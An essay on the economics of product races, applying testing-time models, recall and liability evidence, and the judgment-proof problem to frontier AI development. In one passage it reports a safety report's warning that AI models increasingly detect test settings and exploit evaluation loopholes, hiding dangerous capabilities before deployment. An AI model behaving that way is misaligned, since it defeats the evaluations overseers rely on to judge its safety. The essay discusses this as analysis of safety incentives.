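# Who pays for defects: speed and quality in product races and in AI development

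## What a rushed product costs, and who pays

A company developing a new product has to decide when to stop testing it and start selling it. Another month of testing gives engineers more time to find flaws, but it costs the company wages and sales and may let a rival launch first. Economists and management researchers have studied this choice between speed and quality for decades, in patent races, consumer goods and software. In the last ten years or so, researchers have applied the same reasoning to companies competing to build advanced artificial intelligence.

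In most product markets, a firm that ships a bad product pays for it through lost customers, recalls or lawsuits, and the prospect of paying makes it careful. An AI disaster, however, could mostly harm people who never dealt with the developer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the AI company Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such risks extend far beyond Anthropic's customers, and it is far from clear that a developer would pay for more than a small fraction of the harm.

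A *defect* is a flaw in a released product or AI system that can cause harm, whether or not testing could have found it. The *internalized cost* of a defect is the part of the harm that the developer bears, in money or otherwise. The *external cost* is the part that falls on others and is never charged to the developer. Expected harm is the size of the harm times its probability. The *internalized share*, φ (phi), is the fraction of total expected harm that the developer bears, between 0 and 1. A *third party* is someone harmed by a product they neither made nor bought.

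Harm to third parties is different from external cost. A pedestrian who wins full damages from a carmaker is a third party, but the carmaker bears the cost. A customer who loses money to a software fault and never learns the cause bears an external cost, even though she bought the product.

### What delay costs and what it buys

In *New Product Development*, Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996) collected estimates of the cost of delay. One researcher estimated that each day of delay on a $10,000 car cost $1 million in lost profit. A McKinsey study found that companies lost an average of 33% of after-tax profit when they shipped six months late, but only 3.5% when they overspent their development budget by half. Rushing can be expensive too. General Electric launched a refrigerator with a new type of compressor too early, and had to recall and fix more than a million units.

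In Cohen and his co-authors' model, a product can sell only during a fixed window, so each day of development is a day of lost sales, but a better product wins a larger share of the market. The model implies that a firm should take longer when the market is large and its existing product already earns good margins. It should also take longer when its rival's product is of middling quality. If the rival's product is very weak, the firm already has most of the customers, and if it is very strong, a modest improvement wins over few of them.

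Quality here means performance that buyers notice and will pay for, so it excludes flaws that buyers cannot see or that hurt somebody else.

AI developers face the same choice. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, in the words of the company's head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Two weeks earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that shifting focus to safety would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Developers do sometimes choose to delay, but whether they delay enough depends on how much of the harm they expect to bear.

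### From patent races to AI races

In a patent race, several firms pursue the same invention and the first to reach it takes the patent. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the early models to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), who studied how market structure affects the speed of research. Cohen and his co-authors point out that this literature often fixed the product's performance in advance and gave the whole market to the winner. When performance is fixed, a firm in the model can spend too much or move too fast, but it cannot release a worse product.

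AI race models add a trade-off between safety and speed to earlier models of patent races, a lineage described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In an early AI race model, published by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in 2016, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. Newer work adds a danger that the research itself creates for everyone in the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites this danger as its difference from the classic R&D races.

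Those who use the precedent recognize its limits. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) extends an AI race model to patent races in general, but not to vaccines. A vaccine maker has to show regulators that its product is safe before it can profit from winning, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy without doing so.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that drug companies, which also gain from launching early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If they are right, the comparatively good behavior of other industries is weak evidence about AI, because it depends on incentives that AI developers may not face.

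### A simple model of testing time

Suppose a new AI system contains one serious defect. Testing costs the developer c dollars a month, which covers wages and computing as well as lost sales and lost position. The probability that the defect survives t months of testing is e^(−λt), where λ (lambda) is the rate at which testing finds it. With λ = 0.1, testers who have not yet found the defect have roughly a 10% chance of finding it in the next month. A defect that survives does harm H after launch, and the developer bears the share φ of that harm. The developer's expected total cost is

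ct + φH e^(−λt).

One more month of testing adds c to this sum and removes about λφH e^(−λt) from it. The amount removed shrinks as testing goes on, because the defect becomes less and less likely to be there still. The developer does best to stop when the two are equal, at c = λφH e^(−λt). Solving for t gives the developer's choice:

t = (1/λ) ln(λφH/c).

Society cares about the whole harm, whoever bears it, so its preferred testing time is the same formula with φ = 1. Subtract one from the other and both H and c drop out. The developer stops too early by

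(1/λ) ln(1/φ) months.

If testing costs $100 million a month, λ is 0.1 and the harm is $10 billion, a developer that bears all of the harm tests for 23.0 months, while one that bears a quarter of it tests for 9.2 months.

| Harm (H) | Share borne (φ) | Months of testing | Chance the defect survives | Expected harm at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 | 23.0 | 10% | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.25 | 9.2 | 40% | $4 billion |
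| $100 billion | 1 | 46.1 | 1% | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.25 | 32.2 | 4% | $4 billion |

After 9.2 months of testing, another month would prevent about $400 million of expected harm. The developer would bear only $100 million of that harm, which equals the cost of the extra month, so it launches. Compared with testing for the full 23.0 months, launching at this point saves the developer about $640 million in expected costs and adds $2.25 billion to everyone else's expected losses.

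The shortfall is 13.9 months at either size of harm. A developer that bears a fixed share of the harm tests 23 months longer when the harm is ten times as large, but the expected harm at launch is still four times as high as it should be, however large H becomes.

This result holds only if the share φ stays the same as H grows and λφH is larger than c. The first condition fails once the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. If the second fails, even the first month of testing costs the developer more than it saves, so its best testing time is zero. In the $10 billion example, a developer that bears less than a tenth of the harm does not test at all, and the shortfall is the full 23 months.

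The formula has a precedent in software engineering. *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) credits Okumoto and Goel with the first cost-benefit analysis of when to release a program. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) restates their solution as T = (1/b) ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃), where a is the expected number of faults, b is the rate at which testing finds each one, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of fixing a fault before and after release, and c₃ is the cost of testing per unit of time. This is the same expression with a(c₂ − c₁) in place of φH, and it also gives zero testing when delay costs enough. But all of these costs are the developer's own, so the formula includes a crash's effect on users only if the developer chooses to count it.

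The assumption of steadily diminishing returns is rough but reasonable for ordinary software. Huang and Lyu use records from a database program of 1.3 million lines. Testers removed 328 faults in nineteen weeks, and much longer testing eventually brought the total to 358. In a command-and-control program, testers removed 136 faults in twenty-one weeks, and the count reached 188 only after three and a half years. Huang and Lyu get a better fit by letting the testing effort rise and fall over time, so a constant λ is a simplification even for ordinary software.

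The dollar figures are illustrative, and the assumed cost of delay, $100 million a month, may be much too low for a leading AI company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month, so $100 million is less than 2% of monthly revenue. If a month of delay instead cost a tenth of monthly revenue, a developer that bore the entire $10 billion harm would test for 5.8 months, and one that bore a quarter of it would launch at once.

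Using the same c for the developer and for society is also a simplification. A late developer loses some business to rivals, which is no loss to society, so on this count the model understates how much too early developers launch. But people who would have used the product also lose by waiting, which is a reason to correct in the other direction. Altman and Greg Brockman make the related argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition drives progress and gives people choice. I would not guess which correction is larger in general.

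### Five results about speed and quality

The economics of ordinary products supports five results that people might hope to apply to AI.

1. A costlier defect delays launch. In the model, every doubling of H adds 6.9 months of testing, provided that the developer bears a constant share.

2. A larger prize or more rivals bring launch forward and lower quality. The *prize* is what a developer gains by being first or ahead, beyond what it would earn by arriving level with its rivals. A larger prize makes delay more expensive, and every doubling of c takes 6.9 months off testing. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The result has exceptions: middling rivals can favor a later launch, as Cohen and his co-authors found, and Askell and colleagues note that late entrants sometimes do better than pioneers because they can build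 on the pioneer's research.

3. Repeat business sustains quality. A firm that hopes to sell to the same customers again loses future sales when it sells them something bad, and this raises φ. The customers have to find out, and the firm has to care about sales some years away.

4. Early launch with later repair can be best. Huang and Lyu cite the software engineer Barry Boehm for the finding that correcting an error in operation usually costs about ten times as much as correcting it during testing. Even so, when delay is expensive and the damage before the repair is small, a firm can do better by launching and patching.

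5. Liability equal to the harm produces the right amount of care. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has φ = 1 and picks society's testing time out of self-interest. This requires a court that can trace the harm, a developer that can pay, and a developer that knows roughly what risk it is taking.

### Four ways an AI catastrophe may differ

Askell and colleagues raise four problems that could each interfere with these results. The problems affect different parts of the model, though people often group them together as catastrophe.

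The harm may fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customer. Faulty software for assessing defendants before trial hurts the defendants, while the court is the customer. In the model, φ is low in such cases but not necessarily zero, because a large enough disaster would also hurt the developer. Fudenberg and Koh study the extreme case, in which a disaster permanently ends the profits of every firm in the race. Even then, the firms count only their own losses. In the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs leave out losses to everyone else even when they coordinate perfectly.

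The harm may be too large for the developer to pay for or insure against. A court may then order the developer to pay for all of it, but the developer will not have the money. The unpaid part becomes an external cost, and better liability law alone will not remove it because it arises from the developer's limited means. In the model, φ falls as H rises.

The defect may be invisible before launch. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second International AI Safety Report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. This is a low λ. A developer with φ = 1 would be willing to pay for effective tests, but that doesn't make the available ones effective.

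Launching early relies on being able to repair the damage later, but the harm may be irreversible. A patch can't help people who have already died, and if the failure ends the industry, there will be no later customers to win back.

Any one of these can occur without the others. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake problem that could have injured pedestrians. The harm would have been external, but the company could find the problem, fix it and afford the cost. A small firm's accounting program might ruin so many of its own customers that the firm could never compensate them, even though no outsider was hurt. Tests can miss a billing error that appears only on a rare date, but the company can still refund the customer. A storage company that deletes a customer's only copy of her family photographs cannot restore them, though it may have known the risk and may pay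 her in full.

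## How product markets charge firms for their defects

In ordinary markets, φ, the share of the harm from a defect that a developer bears, depends on whether buyers refuse the product or stop trusting the firm, whether the firm has to take the product back, and whether injured people sue. No contract or statute sets φ. The firm bears these costs only if someone discovers the defect, and some of them arrive years after the launch.

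| Channel | Who must learn what | When the firm pays | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost demand | Buyers must see, before buying, that the product is worse | From the first day of sales | Buyers cannot judge the flaw, or do not mind it |
| Lost reputation | Buyers must discover the flaw later and know whose fault it is | Over years of lost sales | Buyers seldom find out, margins are thin, or the firm does not need repeat business |
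| Recall | The firm or a regulator must find the defect while the product is still in use | Months or years after the sale | The regulator does not press, or owners do not respond |
| Liability | Victims must trace the harm to the product and convince a court | Often years after the injury | Nobody can prove the cause, or the firm cannot pay |

### Lost demand

The model in Cohen and colleagues shows where low quality enters a firm's profit. Buyers want a certain kind of product for T months. The firm spends the first t months developing a new version while it goes on selling the old one, and then sells the new version for the remaining T − t months. Its profit is

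M m₀ t Q₀/(Q₀ + X) + M m₁ (T − t) Q/(Q + X) − wt.

Here M is the total number of units all firms sell in a month, m₀ and m₁ are the profit margins on the old and new versions, and Q₀ and Q are their performance levels. X is the performance of the rival's product, and w is the monthly cost of development. Q rises with t. The new product's performance affects profit only through Q/(Q + X), the firm's market share after launch.

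In a numerical example from the paper, the firm has no older product to sell. If the window is ten months long, the most profitable development time is 3.7 months. The new product then performs 74% as well as the rival's and takes 43% of the market. If the window shrinks to five months, the most profitable development time falls to 2.1 months. The product then performs only 42% as well as the rival's and takes 30% of the market. The firm accepts the smaller share because developing a better product would leave too little time to sell it.

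In this model, a firm that learns to develop faster always launches a better product, but does not necessarily launch it earlier. Engineering tools that speed up AI development might likewise raise quality without leading to earlier launches, as long as buyers notice the improvement.

Spending a month looking for a flaw that no buyer would ever notice costs a firm w plus a month's profit from the new product, minus whatever the old one brings in. The search does not change the firm's market share, so a firm that follows the formula will not spend that month, no matter how many people the flaw might hurt.

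Firms can also rush products when demand would have made waiting more profitable. Hewlett-Packard judged new products by break-even time, the time it takes for revenue to repay the investment, which was 32 months for one pocket calculator. Cohen and his co-authors prove that a firm that minimizes break-even time launches too early to maximize its profit. A follow-up paper, *An analysis of several new product performance metrics* (2000), shows that a target for development cost can have the same effect.

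The classic patent-race models fix the level of performance, so they leave out even this limited penalty for poor quality. In Loury (1979) and in Lee and Wilde (1980), each firm's research spending gives it a chance per month of making a discovery, and the first to succeed collects a fixed prize. Loury's firms pay for their research at the start, while Lee and Wilde's pay as they go until somebody wins. Because of this difference, an extra rival leads each firm to spend less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's, which changes the pace of its research. Neither model includes quality or harm, so these results don't support any conclusion about defects.

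### Lost reputation

Buyers often cannot judge a product until they have used it. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines when the fear of losing future sales will keep a firm honest about such a product if no court will enforce its promises.

Take a firm that sells one unit in each period at price p. A good unit costs cH to make and a bad one costs cL, and buyers cannot tell them apart at the time of sale. An honest firm earns p − cH in every period. If it passes off a bad unit as a good one, it earns an extra cH − cL, once. With probability d buyers find out and never return, which costs the firm p − cH in every later period. At an interest rate of r per period, that lost income is worth (p − cH)/r today. The firm therefore keeps quality high if

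d(p − cH)/r ≥ cH − cL.

Klein and Leffler's version has d = 1 because they assume that buyers tell one another about any cheating at no cost. They also assume that a cheating firm can expand its output before buyers find out, which raises the price needed to keep the firm honest.

Suppose that a good unit costs $80 to make, a bad one costs $60, the price is $90 and buyers return every year. At an interest rate of 10%, the firm's future profit is worth $100. Cheating, by selling a bad unit as a good one, saves $20. If buyers detect cheating 80% of the time, a firm that cheats expects to lose $80, so it stays honest. If they detect it 2% of the time, the firm expects to lose only $2, so it cheats. The price would then have to reach $180 to make honesty profitable. Many buyers would rather have the bad product at a low price than pay $180 for the good one, and in that case nobody sells the good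 one.

The interest rate r in the condition covers the whole time between purchases. If the same buyers return only every ten years, r is about 159%, the future profit is worth little more than $6, and the firm cheats even when buyers catch it 80% of the time. Reputation therefore protects buyers better when they subscribe to a product than when they buy it once a decade. In this respect, AI services are well suited to control by reputation, because customers pay for them by the month or by use.

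When competition drives the price p down to cH, the firm has no future profit to lose and cheats at any value of d. A price war among AI developers would therefore weaken this incentive to maintain quality, even if every customer were well informed.

High margins should attract new firms, but Klein and Leffler point out that informed buyers would distrust a price cut, knowing that a firm with thin margins has little reason to stay honest. The new firms instead compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising and expensive shopfronts. This spending works like collateral, as does any production equipment that the firm could not resell for what it paid. By the same reasoning, the money that an AI developer has sunk into training a model gives it something to lose, while chips that it could sell or rent to others give it much less to lose.

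The mechanism fails altogether if everyone knows when the firm will make its last sale. The firm would cheat in the last period because no later sales depend on it. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality, so the firm has nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Uncertainty about the date can keep the firm honest. An AI developer that expected one decisive breakthrough to end its need for customers would be close to the case in which the mechanism fails.

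In *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, Jovanovic estimates the value of reputation from share-price reactions to recalls. Buyers in his model take a recall as a sign that the firm made too little effort, so the price of its product and its market value drop, then climb steadily until the next defect. He finds that reputation makes up 8.3% of firm value and that welfare is only 26% of the best achievable level. A tax on each recall, paired with a steady subsidy, would close the gap. The exact percentages depend on the model, but a gap this large makes it hard to believe that reputation alone produces enough care.

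### Recalls

Economists have tried to measure the penalty for a defect with event studies, which compare how a firm's share price moves around an announcement with how it normally moves. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman (1985) examined 116 large recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler between 1967 and 1981, along with 32 recall announcements for drugs and medical products. The car makers lost an average of 1.6% of their market value over the eleven trading days around a recall. The drug makers lost 6.1% over ten trading days, about twelve times the direct cost of destroying or replacing the product.

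Jarrell and Peltzman could not fully explain why shareholders' losses were so much larger than the direct costs of a recall. They thought the losses might even exceed the harm to society, though they had only fragmentary figures for that harm. Competitors' shares also fell, by about 1% on average during car recalls. Some of the loss may therefore reflect bad news for the whole industry, such as the prospect of stricter regulation, and competitors share that part with the careless firm.

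Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined these results in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. Bromiley and Marcus (1989) made a broader challenge in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*. They collected 147 large recalls by four American car makers from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. They kept the 91 that the *Wall Street Journal* had not foreshadowed, since investors may already have allowed for the others. For each recall, they used the share's average daily return over 229 earlier trading days as a baseline.

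The shares fell by 0.64% over the day before the announcement and the day itself, then gained 1.11% over the sixth and seventh trading days afterwards. Bromiley and Marcus allow that this rebound may be an anomaly. Their method does not remove movements of the stock market as a whole, so a general rise in the market could have produced it.

Their other results do not depend on the rebound. When they averaged across all the companies in each period, the loss was statistically significant only in 1977–78, when the federal safety regulator was forcing recalls so vigorously that companies recalled more cars than they built. Individual recalls had almost no visible effect. More than 40% of the share-price reactions were positive, and on 64% of the announcement days the *Journal* carried other news about the same company. A manager who had been through a few recalls could easily have concluded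 that investors did not care about them.

The two studies agree fairly well on the immediate fall in the share price, which Jarrell and Peltzman put at 0.81% over the three days around the announcement. Bromiley and Marcus mainly object that we cannot tell from the size of the penalty whether it deters anyone. A firm deciding whether to fix a defect will multiply the penalty by the chance of incurring it, and compare the result with what it gains by leaving the defect alone.

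They worked this out for the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. Ford had rushed the Pinto to market in 38 months instead of the usual 43. Their estimates cover 1.5 million cars and are in millions of 1981 dollars.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by not fixing the fuel tank | 16.5 | 34.5 |
| Earned by launching sooner | 12.4 | 20.1 |
| Cost of lawsuits | −23.6 | −33.6 |
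| Gain if there is no recall | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| Direct cost of a recall, including lost sales | 33.8 | 150.8 |
| Chance of a recall at which the gain disappears | 16% | 14% |

Leaving the defect in place was profitable if the chance of a recall was below about one in seven. Some managers may have measured the cost of a recall by the average fall in the share price, which was about $27 million for a company of Ford's size. Only a higher chance of a recall would have deterred them, 20% on the low estimate of the gain from leaving the defect in place and nearly 80% on the high estimate.

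The real chance of a recall may well have been lower. Between 1981 and 1987 the regulator asked for 29 recalls of American cars, light trucks and vans, and only seven of the requests led to any recall. The regulator had already found and documented those defects, so the chance would be smaller for a defect still in the design stage.

These figures were reconstructed later and do not show what Ford's managers knew or calculated when they approved the car. Ford recalled the Pinto in 1978, so on either estimate it lost money on the defect. But the risk of a recall has little influence on a firm that thinks one is unlikely, even if a recall would wipe out its profit.

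The market penalty also depends heavily on the government. In the table, raising the chance of a recall from 10% to 20% turns a profit into a loss under both estimates, and much of that chance depends on the regulator. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it far more easily than Ford could reach 1.5 million drivers, more than 30% of whom would ignore the recall letter. But the developer still has to learn that something is wrong and have a reason to act.

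### Product liability

In the Pinto table, the lawsuits cost Ford less than it had gained from the defect, and Bromiley and Marcus conclude that the courts alone would not have deterred it. But the lawsuits took back 82% of the gain on the low estimate and 62% on the high one, so a much smaller threat of recall was enough to make the defect unprofitable. The chance of a recall had to be about 15%, whereas without the lawsuits it would have had to be 86% on the low estimate and 36% on the high one.

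Legal scholars disagree about how often the benefits of product liability justify its cost. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that for many widely sold products they do not, because customers and regulators already push their makers toward safety and many victims already have insurance that covers their losses. They also estimate that legal and administrative expenses are at least as large as the payments victims receive.

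John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They consider the evidence that liability fails to improve safety far too thin to justify abandoning it, and they doubt that markets and regulators catch as much as Polinsky and Shavell suppose. They also reject the idea that deterrence and insurance are liability's only purposes. On their view, a person injured by a defective product has a right to hold the maker to account, even if the lawsuit makes no future product safer.

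The argument about rights does not depend on accident statistics. The argument about safety is empirical, because it depends on how well the other channels work without liability. The Pinto figures support Goldberg and Zipursky on this point, though one car cannot settle the question for products in general. For AI, the disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because Polinsky and Shavell's case against liability assumes informed customers and active regulators. Their case is weaker for products that lack them or that mainly endanger bystanders.

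Liability can also discourage useful products, particularly when it falls on the wrong firm. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened after jaw implants made by a small company, Vitek, began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants. DuPont largely won in court, but at great expense, and large suppliers withdrew from the market for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that after the lawsuits, patenting in implants fell sharply relative to patenting in other medical devices, while patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not decline significantly.

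For DuPont, implants were a tiny market with a large legal risk, so leaving was cheaper than staying and being careful. A law that let victims of an AI failure sue any solvent supplier, such as the company that rented out the computers, might similarly drive suppliers away. The study shows that raising total liability is a poor substitute for placing it on the firm that can find the defect. It does not establish that society lost on balance, since some of the undeveloped implants might have been dangerous.

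### Carrying the incentives over to AI

Askell and colleagues start from the standard economic account of these channels. A company should take most of the value of safety into account if it knows how safe its product is, if buyers can find out too, and if it expects to deal with customers and regulators for a long time. They argue that AI companies have the same incentives as other firms, but weaker.

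Their first doubt is whether buyers can judge safety. Airline passengers cannot evaluate aviation software, and customers are in much the same position with a complex AI model. Customers could wait to see which systems fail, but they and the public would be exposed to the failures in the meantime. This affects the first two channels most. Buyers who cannot judge a system's safety will not pay more for a safer one, and a low chance of detection undermines reputation, as the $90 example shows. Business customers can at least measure how often a model gets their own tasks wrong, but a model reliable at office work may still be dangerous in other ways.

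A second doubt is that developers may misjudge the risk of their own systems, which is a problem for all four channels. A developer that would pay for all the harm it causes still tests too little if it thinks harm is a tenth as likely as it is. Regulators with the same poor information may be too strict as easily as too lenient.

The third doubt depends on how AI progresses. If one company could leap many years ahead of its rivals, the advantage might be worth so much that customers' opinions hardly mattered, and courts might be too slow to respond. Askell and her co-authors call the case for a race with a definite finish line speculative, and they note that companies may instead compete to stay ahead indefinitely. Reputation matters much more in an endless race, because a company always has future sales to protect. Most of the industry's present business looks more like the endless race,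 but the most dangerous systems might be the ones that let a company win outright.

Askell and her co-authors also point out that companies consist of people, many of whom do not want to hurt anyone. They treat firms as pure profit-seekers as a deliberate worst case, and warn that this assumption can become self-fulfilling. A developer whose staff would refuse to release a dangerous model bears part of the harm in a non-financial form, so its φ is higher than its legal and commercial exposure would suggest. They still expect competition to weaken this restraint, because a company that slows down out of conscience falls behind one that does not.

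### What keeps drug makers careful

Askell and her co-authors say the most plausible explanation for the drug industry's caution is a combination of regulation, liability and market forces. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) states the point more firmly. It says a race to the bottom on safety remains rare in the industry because of strict approval, heavy liability, damage to reputation, and the preference of patients, doctors and insurers for proven medicines. Its source is Askell and her co-authors, so it adds no independent evidence.

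Liability and lost customers raise φ but leave the company to choose how long to test. A rule requiring approval before sale sets a minimum amount of testing whatever φ is, even for a company that expects to pay for none of the harm. Long drug trials are therefore weak evidence that drug companies bear the cost of their failures, since the same trials would take place if the companies bore very little of it.

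Markets where companies could sell drugs without convincing a strict regulator provide a better test. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic without testing its solvent for toxicity, and the medicine killed more than a hundred people. The company could lose customers, damage its reputation and be sued, but it had no duty to show that the medicine was safe. Congress created that duty the following year. Around 1960, companies sold the sedative thalidomide in dozens of countries, and it caused severe malformations in thousands of children. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence, and the drug never went on general sale, although some patients received it through doctors who were testing it.

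Two disasters are too few to show how often drug makers cut corners, and companies at the time knew less about testing than they do now. But in both cases the company launched the drug despite the commercial penalties for failure. In the second case, a demand for evidence before sale prevented most of the harm in one large country.

The market does punish drug makers for defects, with an average loss of 6.1% in Jarrell and Peltzman's sample. But the punishment comes after the sale, and mostly for products that had already come through a regulated system. The incentives that remain once a company has approval are less reassuring. Grey and Segerie report that the maker of the painkiller OxyContin learned of the risk of addiction and went on marketing the drug aggressively. Addiction brought customers back for more, so the defect increased sales, the opposite of the first channel's usual effect.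 Liability reached the company only years after the harm had spread.

Approval deserves only part of the credit. Drug companies have their own reasons to drop a drug that is likely to fail in use, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to report problems that regulators have missed. But approval looks like the main reason they do not launch too early. Grey and Segerie judged in 2025 that most uses of AI faced little or no approval process. The drug industry's record is therefore better evidence of what approval before release could do for AI than of how careful AI developers will be without it.

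## Harm to outsiders and the limit of what a firm can pay

Patients who learn that a drug is dangerous stop taking it, and its maker loses sales. Customers have much less reason to stop buying a product that endangers somebody else. For example, a criminal who uses an AI system to help shut down a hospital's computers may be entirely satisfied with the system.

### Why buyers overlook harm to strangers

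Steven Shavell compared restaurants with taxis in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Diners who knew how likely each restaurant was to poison them would weigh that risk along with the price of a meal, and restaurants would take proper precautions even if nobody could sue. Passengers who knew how likely each taxi was to hit a pedestrian would have no such reason to choose a safer one, because somebody else would be hurt, so the information would not protect pedestrians.

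Reputation is a weak protection for outsiders for the same reason. In Klein and Leffler's account, a cheated buyer leaves because the product was worth less to her than she thought. If the defect hurts only strangers, the product was worth what she paid, and she may keep buying it even after reading about the victims. Some customers do care about the victims, and a bank or a hospital may drop a supplier to protect its own reputation. But neither conscience nor fear of bad publicity need be in proportion to the harm.

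A regulator can still force a recall, and might have done so over Volkswagen's brakes if the company had not acted, but then the pressure comes from the government. Of the four channels, only liability lets injured strangers make the developer pay.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws a similar conclusion from the economic literature on accidents and competition. Firms have commercial reasons to avoid hurting their customers, so liability matters more when the victims are outsiders. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and has an interest in the subject, but the point also follows from Shavell's reasoning.

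### Strict liability for the full harm

Under *strict liability*, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under a *negligence* rule, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, uses an example in which an accident does 100 units of harm to compare the two rules.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
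|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society. High care prevents more accidents, but the extra 3 units of spending prevent only 2 units of harm. A firm that never has to pay takes no care. A strictly liable firm bears every cost in the last column, so it picks moderate care. This is result 5 in its simplest form, with φ = 1. The court has to measure the harm but doesn't have to know which level of care was best.

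A negligence rule can also produce moderate care, if the court knows that moderate care is the right standard. But a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so its prices don't cover that harm. In Shavell's taxi example, fares are then too low, people take too many rides, and careful drivers hit too many pedestrians. Strict liability raises fares by the expected harm. By the same reasoning, a negligence rule for AI would leave the price of a model too low and lead people to use too much of it, even if every developer tested properly.

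### When the customer does the damage

Much of the harm people fear from AI would involve a user misusing it. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) studies this problem for products such as guns, cars and lawnmowers. In its model, both the manufacturer and the customer can make an accident less likely, and customers can see how safe a product is before buying it.

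Hay and Spier find that the law should hold only customers liable if they can pay for all the harm they do. A customer who expects to pay for injuries will be careful, and will also pay more for a product that makes injuries less likely. Demand then gives firms a reason to make safer products, which it does not do when customers aren't liable for harm to strangers. A hospital or a bank that had to pay for harm done by its AI agents would have good reason to question its supplier closely about them.

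This fails when customers cannot pay for the harm they cause. They take too little care, and they won't pay extra for safety features that mainly protect others. Hay and Spier propose that the customer pay as much as possible and the manufacturer pay the rest. The manufacturer then has the right incentive to make the product safe, and the product's price reflects the harm that customers cannot pay for. Customers still take too little care because they have so little to lose.

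Making a manufacturer pay for harm that its customers can't pay for can backfire when some customers are much more dangerous than others and the manufacturer can't tell them apart. Suppose a million people subscribe to an AI service, and a hundred of them are criminals who each do $10 million of harm that they can't pay for. The developer owes $1 billion, which adds $1,000 to the cost of each subscription. Ordinary users leave if the service is worth less to them than the new price, but the criminals stay because they expect to profit from their crimes. The same $1 billion is then spread over fewer subscribers. Hay and Spier show that in cases like this, society may do better to hold only the users liable, even though they can't pay.

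Hay and Spier's objection is weaker for AI that a developer runs on its own servers. They note that manufacturers usually cannot control a product after they sell it, but the developer of a hosted model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. If the threat of liability leads it to stop half the criminals, the extra cost per subscription falls by half. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download is closer to the gun maker's position.

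Nuclear law already partly takes this approach. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators are responsible for harm other people cause if the operators failed to take adequate security measures. It argues that AI companies should likewise stay responsible for misuse of their systems.

### A cap on payment

Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers can pay whatever they owe. A firm is *judgment-proof* if its assets and insurance are too small to pay the damages it could owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell observes that someone with $30,000 treats a possible debt of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything. An electric company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even though it would not do so if it had to cover the whole risk.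 The company might also spend too little on the plant's safety.

In the testing model, suppose the law holds a developer liable for all the harm, but the developer has only K = $2.5 billion to lose. Its expected total cost is

ct + min(H, K) e^(−λt).

As before, testing costs $100 million a month and λ is 0.1.

| Harm (H) | Share borne (φ) | Society's testing time | Developer's testing time | Expected harm when the developer launches |
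|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 100% | 6.9 months | 6.9 months | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | 25% | 23.0 months | 9.2 months | $4 billion |
| $100 billion | 2.5% | 46.1 months | 9.2 months | $40 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.25% | 69.1 months | 9.2 months | $400 billion |

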